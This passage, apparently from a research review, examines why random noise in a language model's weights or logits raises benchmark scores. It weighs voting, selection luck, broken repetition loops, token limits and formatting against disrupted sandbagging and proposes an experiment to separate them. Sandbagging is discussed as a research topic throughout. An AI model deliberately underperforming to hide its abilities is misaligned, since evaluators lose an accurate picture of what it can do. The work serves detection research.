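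|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.8 | 92.0 | 85.0 | 91.8 |
| GSM8K | 81.4 | 89.0 | 89.5 | 89.6 |
| MATH-500 | 61.5 | 67.3 | 73.7 | 70.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 26.5 | 38.2 | 35.4 | 38.0 |
| MBPP | 60.5 | 73.6 | 75.1 | 73.2 |

In Gan and Isola's experiments, voting over samples hardly improved on a single greedy response and sometimes did worse. Dufour and colleagues sampled 50 responses at a temperature of 0.7 and found that voting gave nearly all the improvement that weight noise did. Different sampling settings may explain the discrepancy. The stronger control leaves little for weight-space experts to explain in this model, and Gan and Isola's argument that RandOpt beats voting no longer counts much against sandbagging.

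Sampling also takes much less computation to prepare, since it needs no search. Testing 5,000 copies on 200 problems means generating a million responses before answering the first real question. After the search, a vote among fifty responses takes about the same amount of computation with either method.

### When selection still matters

Voting works badly if the model rarely gives the right answer or gives the same wrong answer too often. Selection can then improve the group of voters. Under the original protocol, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 12.5% on Countdown with greedy decoding and 24.9% with ordinary sampling and voting. Selected copies with weight noise reached 33.2%, and those with logit noise reached 40.4%. A lower sampling temperature narrows the gap but doesn't close it. In a separate comparison, ordinary voting peaked at 34.3%, at a temperature of 0.12, while weight noise reached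 37.4%.

Dufour and colleagues prove that selection can help only if the noise persists from one problem to the next. Suppose someone drew 1,000 ordinary samples for each practice problem, numbered them, and kept the fifty numbers with the best scores. The program would draw each sample afresh on the next problem, so the new sample 17 would have no connection to the earlier one, and a vote of the chosen fifty would be no better than a vote of any other fifty. A noised copy keeps the same noise, so the experimenter can learn something about its later answers from its practice score.

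However, the gains from selection may have little to do with ability. In the chemistry task, models assign a reaction to one of ten classes. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 6.3% at first, and selected copies with either kind of noise reached 31.9%. A program that always gave the most common class would also score 31.9%, so the higher score doesn't show that the model got better at chemistry.

Selection also requires problems with known answers, and voting requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or letters. Both groups of researchers name this as a limit. A majority vote can't easily choose among fifty stories, for example.

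### Are the selected copies better on new problems?

The best copy's score on the selection problems exaggerates its ability, just as the best of many benchmark runs does. In the Countdown experiment with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, Dufour and colleagues found a copy that beat the original by 11 points on the 200 selection problems but by only 2.4 points on the test. On 200 new problems, selected copies averaged 69.7% and random copies 69.4%, so selection added almost nothing to the accuracy of individual copies. The original scored 67.7%.

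Cendra and colleagues examined this effect more closely while looking for a single copy that performed well without voting. They used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose which noise to try next. They kept the search manageable by limiting it to combinations of 64 random directions in weight space. In 200 trials, this method usually found a copy at least as good as the best single copy RandOpt found in 1,000.

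In one run on GSM8K, all 200 copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct were tested on new problems. Higher selection scores went with higher test scores, but only up to a selection score of about 80%. Above that, test scores stayed at about 68%, even for copies with selection scores as high as 88%. The selection score was therefore useful for ruling out bad copies but not for finding the best of the good ones.

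On MATH-500, the better search method raised the same model's selection score from 58.0% to 63.8%, but the model's test score fell slightly, from 41.0% to 40.4%. Cendra and colleagues conclude that if there is no better copy nearby, a more effective search only fits the selection problems more closely. On GSM8K, using 1,000 selection problems instead of 200 improved the results.

Their preliminary results include one exception. In ten runs with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown, the chosen copies averaged 19.7%, compared with 15.5% for the original, but one copy reached 34.5%. Its selection score, 42.2%, was also far above the others. This copy seems to have been much better at the task without any voting. Later runs, including some that searched the same 64 directions, did not find another copy like it.

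Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, tested how common such copies are in 18 models. For most models, they drew 300 sets of noise at each of six strengths. They chose the 20 copies that scored highest on 32 GSM8K problems and tested them on 64 others. A copy counted as an expert if it gained at least ten percentage points on the new problems and still wrote fluently, meaning that at least half of the two-word sequences in its output were distinct. This rule excludes copies that mostly repeat themselves.

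On average, 20% of the retested copies were experts. The share was 87% in Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3.5-9B, but at most 3% in ten other models.

Luck alone could produce a few experts in a test this small. Suppose the noise changes the result on 16 of the 64 problems, and each change is equally likely to be for better or worse. About 4% of copies would then gain the seven problems needed to pass. The ten weakest models may therefore have no real experts, but 87% is far too high to be luck. Voting cannot explain the 87% either, because the test used single copies, but better formatting still could.

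The same search hardly ever worked for nine other behaviours, such as answering in French, writing like a pirate or copying the input. Only 1.3% of the retested copies were experts. Neural thickets therefore exist for some models and tasks but are not a general property of large models.

### How noise without information about a task could help

Gröger and colleagues offer an explanation that fits parts of both readings. They trained "shift adapters", which add one constant vector to the model's internal states at each layer, whatever the input. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA adapters, whose changes can depend on the input, reached 74.5%. The models apparently already had most of what they needed for these tasks, and adding constant vectors was enough to make them use it.

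If the same push helps with every problem in a task, random noise only has to push the model in roughly the right direction and doesn't need to contain any information about individual problems. Gröger and colleagues measured how far they could rotate or rescale a trained push before the behaviour disappeared. The search for experts succeeded in 17% of the cases where this range was widest and in none where it was narrowest.

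Of the problems the original model got wrong, a GSM8K expert also tended to solve the same ones as the trained shift adapter. The overlap was 1.36 times what chance would give. But a new shift adapter trained on the experts' answers kept only 48% of their improvement, so a constant push does not account for everything the experts did.

On this account, Gan and Isola seem to disagree less with Dufour and colleagues. A fixed logit bias is also a constant push, applied at the last step instead of inside the model. Both kinds of noise could therefore favour a habit that suits the task, such as writing out each step or ending with the answer in the right place. Gröger and colleagues did not test logit noise, so this is an inference.

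Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence that the selected weight noise contains something useful beyond a set of voters. They repeatedly split the best fifty perturbations into two halves and compared the main directions in which each half varied. The halves overlapped more than random directions would in all 25 combinations of model and task. Dufour and colleagues compared selected perturbations in pairs and found them no more alike than random ones, but a weak shared pattern can be undetectable in any single pair when the space has billions of dimensions.

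Zhang and colleagues then combined the perturbations into one model using a method called CoRP, which gives more weight to perturbations that scored well and point in compatible directions. CoRP tests the combined change on separate problems and keeps the original model if the improvement is not reliable. If the change succeeds, CoRP can draw new noise around the improved model and repeat the process.

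With 500 perturbations, CoRP improved the original models by 8.1 points on average. That is more than half of the 14.4 points that RandOpt gained with fifty responses per problem. On Countdown, CoRP raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 10.8% to 42.3%, although the best single copy in RandOpt had gained nothing. Voting cannot explain CoRP's gains, because it produces only one response per problem. But CoRP combines many scored perturbations and can search again from the result, so it is closer to ordinary training than to a random disturbance.

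## How much of a score gain can come from broken loops?

Breaking loops cannot raise a score by more than the share of responses that loop. Noise could in principle add many points this way for a model that loops on a third of its problems, but at most one point for a model that loops on one in a hundred. Many of the published gains come from tests where a loop is impossible, and most of the rest have at least one other plausible cause.

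### An accounting formula

Suppose that without noise, a share *L* of the responses loop until the token limit and score zero. With noise, a share *e* of these responses escape, and a share *a* of the escaped ones reach the right answer. Noise also changes some of the other responses, and on balance their accuracy falls by *d*. The change in the score is then

$$\text{gain} = L \times e \times a - (1 - L) \times d$$

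Any new loops that the noise starts count towards *d*.

For example, Pipis and colleagues measured a loop rate *L* of 0.30 for OpenThinker3-1.5B on AIME. Suppose noise ends 80% of these loops, 30% of the freed responses are correct, and accuracy on the responses that didn't loop falls by five percentage points. The freed responses then add 7.2 points to the overall score and the others subtract 3.5, for a net gain of 3.7 points.

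Only the loop rate in this example was measured. The compressed Qwen3-32B model offers a rough comparison for the accuracy of responses that escape a loop. Raising its temperature to 0.6 cut the share of looping responses by 10.8 percentage points and raised accuracy by 4.4 points. If nothing else changed, about 41% of the responses that no longer looped were right. But only 38% of the loops disappeared, compared with the 80% assumed in the example.

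With the assumed values, noise helps only if the model loops on more than about 17% of the problems. Below that, the damage to other responses outweighs the benefit. The table keeps the same values for *e*, *a* and *d* and changes only the loop rate:

| Loop rate | Most that broken loops could add | Change with the assumed values | Highest improvement ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 point | −4.7 points | 1.01 |
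| 4% | 4 points | −3.8 points | 1.04 |
| 10% | 10 points | −2.1 points | 1.11 |
| 30% | 30 points | +3.7 points | 1.43 |
| 76% | 76 points | +17.0 points | 4.17 |

The last column shows the improvement ratio, 1/(1 − *L*), that would result if noise ended every loop, the freed responses were right as often as the rest, and nothing got worse. Real ratios should usually be lower, because most reasoning models loop more on hard problems. Phi-4-reasoning could be an exception, since it often loops after finding the answer.

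The 76% in the last row is the loop rate of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on AIME. An honest model that loops this often could in theory reach a higher ratio than most of the sandbagging models that Tice and colleagues tested.

The formula assumes that a looped response scores zero, but a lenient grading program may take the last number in the text as the answer, and a looping model may be repeating the right number. If looped responses already score *s* on average, *a* − *s* replaces *a* in the formula, and breaking loops adds less. The loop rate must also exclude responses that repeat themselves for a while and then finish, since these can already be right.

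### Tests with no room for a loop

Answers on ARC, MMLU, WMDP and BoolQ are too short to loop. For example, Tice and colleagues used a sandbagging prompt that limited the Phi-3 models to "a single character" and nothing else. Any gain on these benchmarks must have a cause other than broken loops, whether the model is honest or sandbagging.

These tests therefore show how high the ratio gets without loops. It averages 1.037 across the 20 results for honest models on the four benchmarks. On GSM8K, the four ratios for honest models (1.143, 1.075, 1.000 and 1.000) average 1.055. Loops might explain part of the difference, but four results are too few to tell.

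For loops alone to produce Llama-3-8B's ratio of 1.143, the model would have to loop on at least 12.5% of the problems. That minimum assumes that noise ended every loop and that the freed responses were as accurate as the others. If noise ended 80% of the loops and the freed responses were half as accurate, the loop rate would have to be 26%. Nobody has reported a loop rate for these tests. Chen and Wang found that a related model, Llama-3.1-8B, solved 83.4% of GSM8K at its default settings, so at most 16.6% of its responses could have failed by looping. If Llama-3-8B was about as accurate, loops would have to explain most of its failures, which is possible but unlikely.

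Mistral Large failed only two of its 30 problems without noise, so both failures would have to be loops. If the two models with a ratio of 1.000 looped at all, the noise did not rescue enough responses to make up for the ones it spoiled.

### Answers that needed more tokens

A response can reach the token limit because it is long, even if it does not repeat itself. The experiments of Dufour and colleagues show how much this can matter. They tested the same models on MATH-500 with a limit of 1,024 tokens, as in Gan and Isola's original study, and with a limit of 2,048. These are the greedy scores without any noise:

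| Model | Limit of 1,024 | Limit of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 29.0% | 29.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 47.3% | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 58.7% | 62.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 51.0% | 63.3% |

OLMo solved 37 more of the 300 test problems with the longer token limit, a gain of 12.3 points. Apart from rounding differences, greedy decoding produces the same first 1,024 tokens under either limit, so the longer limit helps only responses that the shorter one cut off. At least 37 of OLMo's responses were therefore unfinished at 1,024 tokens but later reached the right answer.

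Few of these 37 responses were probably loops, because a looping response would have had to escape without help. OLMo probably writes longer solutions than the Qwen models.

Doubling the limit raises OLMo's score by an amount equivalent to an improvement ratio of 1.24. This is higher than 1.18, the lowest ratio Tice and colleagues found for a sandbagging model, even though nobody added noise to OLMo and it was not hiding anything.

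Noise could produce a similar gain without breaking a loop if the noised copy writes shorter solutions that finish within the limit. The accounting formula then needs another term, *C* × *f* × *c*, where *C* is the share of responses that the limit cuts off while they are still making progress, *f* is the share of these that noise shortens enough to finish, and *c* is their accuracy. For OLMo, *C* is 12.3%, so a noised copy that finished half of these responses correctly would gain about six points.

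However, token limits do not seem to explain most of the gains from voting. A majority vote over ordinary samples raised OLMo's MATH-500 score by 16.3 points with a limit of 1,024 tokens and by 14.4 points with a limit of 2,048. For fifty noised copies chosen from 5,000, the gains were 19.0 and 17.4 points. If voting had mainly made up for answers that needed slightly more tokens, the longer limit should have removed much more of the gain. These results do not rule out loops as an explanation, because a loop that fills 1,024 tokens can just as easily fill 2,048.

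Low token limits also make loops harder to detect. In 1,024 tokens, a passage of more than about 52 tokens cannot recur the 20 times that Pipis and colleagues' rule requires. Raising the limit in several steps would help to separate loops from long but productive responses. Fewer productive responses should reach the limit at each step, while most loops should still reach it.

The baseline can be uncertain even when the limit stays the same. Gan and Isola reported 60.6% for OLMo on MATH-500, but Dufour and colleagues got 51.0% from the released code with the same limit. Weight noise and voting added 13.1 points in the original study and 19.0 in the repeat. The gain was larger in the repeat mostly because the baseline was lower. Neither study reports how many responses looped or reached the limit.

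### Missing answers in a majority vote

A vote can also remove the effect of loops without ending any of them. Suppose each of fifty copies has a 60% chance of looping on a problem, a 25% chance of answering correctly and a 15% chance of giving a particular wrong answer. A single copy is right a quarter of the time.

If the program ignores responses without an answer, about twenty copies vote, and the right answer wins about 87% of the time. If the program counts "no answer" as an answer, "no answer" wins almost every vote and the problem scores zero. The copies loop 60% of the time in both cases.

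Neither Gan and Isola nor Dufour and colleagues state which rule they use for missing answers. Gan and Isola's pseudocode collects the answers from the selected copies and takes a majority vote, with no step for missing ones. In Dufour and colleagues' description, decoding stops at an end marker or after a fixed number of steps, and a fixed procedure then extracts the final answer from the text. The description does not specify what this procedure returns when the text contains no answer.

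If fifty noised copies beat one greedy response, that doesn't prove that noise broke the loops. Some copies may never have looped on that problem, and the vote may have ignored the ones that did. Choosing copies by their scores on practice problems can add to this effect, because it tends to remove copies that often fail to finish. Reporting the loop rate and accuracy of single copies alongside the result of the vote would address this problem. A vote over ordinary samples, with the same rule for missing answers, would show how much of the gain depends on the noise.

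### Other causes that can look like an escape

Some of Dufour and colleagues' results suggest that greedy decoding itself held the score down. In one set of Countdown experiments, they added noise to one group of weights at a time in OLMo's first layer. For several of these groups, 92% to 98% of the noised copies beat the original on the 200 selection problems, far more than the roughly 50% expected if noise helped and harmed equally often.

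We would expect this if the original often got stuck and almost any disturbance freed it. But the original may also have been unlucky on these 200 problems. On 200 new problems, random copies with noise in all their weights averaged only 1.7 points more than the original. Broken loops could produce that gain if about 7% of the responses looped, the escape rate and accuracy were the same as in the worked example, and there were no losses elsewhere. A slightly different way of searching for the right combination of numbers could also produce it.

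Better formatting is another possible cause of a score gain, and it can be hard to distinguish from a broken loop. Suppose a model works out the right number but never puts it after the required marker, and repeats its last sentence until it reaches the length limit. A strict checker marks this as wrong. If noise then leads to a properly finished answer, Gan and Isola's analysis of GSM8K could count the gain as a corrected format, even though a loop had stopped the model from finishing its answer. Their format category may therefore include some broken loops, and finding them would require counting repetitions.

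Noise can also change which answers a model prefers. Dufour and colleagues tested this with an image classifier, which gives one label per picture and cannot loop. They added fixed random numbers to the label scores, kept the ten versions that did best on a validation set and combined their predictions by vote. On a set of satellite images, accuracy in the worst-performing region rose 6.2 points from 35.1%. On Waterbirds, a test with two classes of birds, accuracy for the worst-performing group rose 5.0 points from 78.9%.

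They then made a correction without any randomness. For each label *c*, they added

$$b_c = \ln \pi_{\text{true}}(c) - \ln \pi_{\text{pred}}(c)$$

to its score, where $\pi_{\text{true}}(c)$ is how often the label is correct in the validation data and $\pi_{\text{pred}}(c)$ is how often the classifier chooses it. This raises labels that the classifier uses too rarely and lowers those it uses too often. The correction alone gained 3.7 points on the satellite images and 5.0 on Waterbirds, so most of the benefit of the noise came from a better balance between the labels. On ImageNet, where the training and test images were similar, neither noise in the scores nor noise in the weights made much difference.

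The same could happen in a multiple-choice test. If a model chooses option C too often, noise that makes C less likely can raise its score without improving its knowledge. A similar shift seems to explain part of OLMo's gain on the chemistry task. Logit noise gave a higher score there than weight noise, 42.7% against 39.4%, because it made the model choose the most common class more often. When every class counted equally, weight noise scored higher, 29.7% against 26.7%.

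To isolate the effect of voting, Dufour and colleagues also averaged the weights of selected copies into one model, which gave one response per problem. This model scored 62.0% on MATH-500, compared with 63.3% for the original. The result agrees with other evidence that most of the gain comes from the vote, but the test is weak because averaging fifty independent sets of noise shrinks the noise to about a seventh of its strength, leaving the averaged model very close to the original.

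To avoid the vote in a different way, Gan and Isola trained the original model on responses that the fifty copies had written to difficult practice problems. After this training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct solved 74.9% of GSM8K with one response per problem, compared with 76.4% for the voting copies and 58.8% for the original model. The training may have taught the model to reason better, to use the right format or to finish its answers, but the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

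### An experiment that would separate the causes

Each cause should produce gains on different problems, so an experimenter can separate the causes by comparing individual responses. The experiment needs at least two honest models, one that often loops under greedy decoding and one that rarely does. Each would answer the same problems in four conditions: greedy decoding, sampling at the recommended temperature, greedy decoding with weight noise, and greedy decoding with fixed logit noise. Repeating some of the greedy runs without noise would show how much rounding errors alone change the responses.

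The experimenter should choose the noise strength on separate problems and then draw several new sets of noise for the test. The main result would be the average over these draws, so that one lucky draw could not determine it. The two kinds of noise should also change about the same number of tokens in ordinary text. Otherwise, one might do better only because it is stronger.

For every response, a program would record whether the text looped, where the repetition began and ended, whether the response reached the token limit, and whether it contained an answer in the required form. It would grade each answer with both a strict and a lenient checker. Comparing the greedy and noised responses to each problem then gives *L*, *e*, *a* and *d* directly. It also shows where the gains occurred:

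| Cause | What the results should look like |
|---|---|
| Broken loops | Gains mainly on problems where the greedy response looped; sampling at the recommended temperature gives similar gains |
| Shorter answers | Gains on responses that reached the limit without repetition; they shrink when the limit rises |
| Better format | The strict score rises but the lenient score hardly changes |
| Shifted answer preferences | Gains on problems whose right answer is an option that the noised copy favours; they disappear when every option counts equally |
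| Selection luck | The chosen noise loses its advantage on new problems |
| Voting | The vote improves but the average single copy does not |
| Disrupted sandbagging | Gains on complete, well-formatted wrong answers; ordinary sampling does not reproduce them |

Several causes can act at once, and the last row would not prove sandbagging, because noise might also correct an ordinary mistake in reasoning. The model that rarely loops is a further check. If noise helps it as much as it helps the other model, broken loops cannot be the main reason for the gain.

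The noise is present from the first token, so this design also counts it as an escape when a loop never starts. Measuring only escapes from existing loops would require another run that adds noise to greedy responses that are already looping.

The number of problems needed depends mostly on the loop rate. To estimate an escape rate of 80% to within ten percentage points, the experimenter needs about 60 looping responses. That takes about 200 problems if the model loops on 30% of them, and about 6,000 if it loops on 1%.
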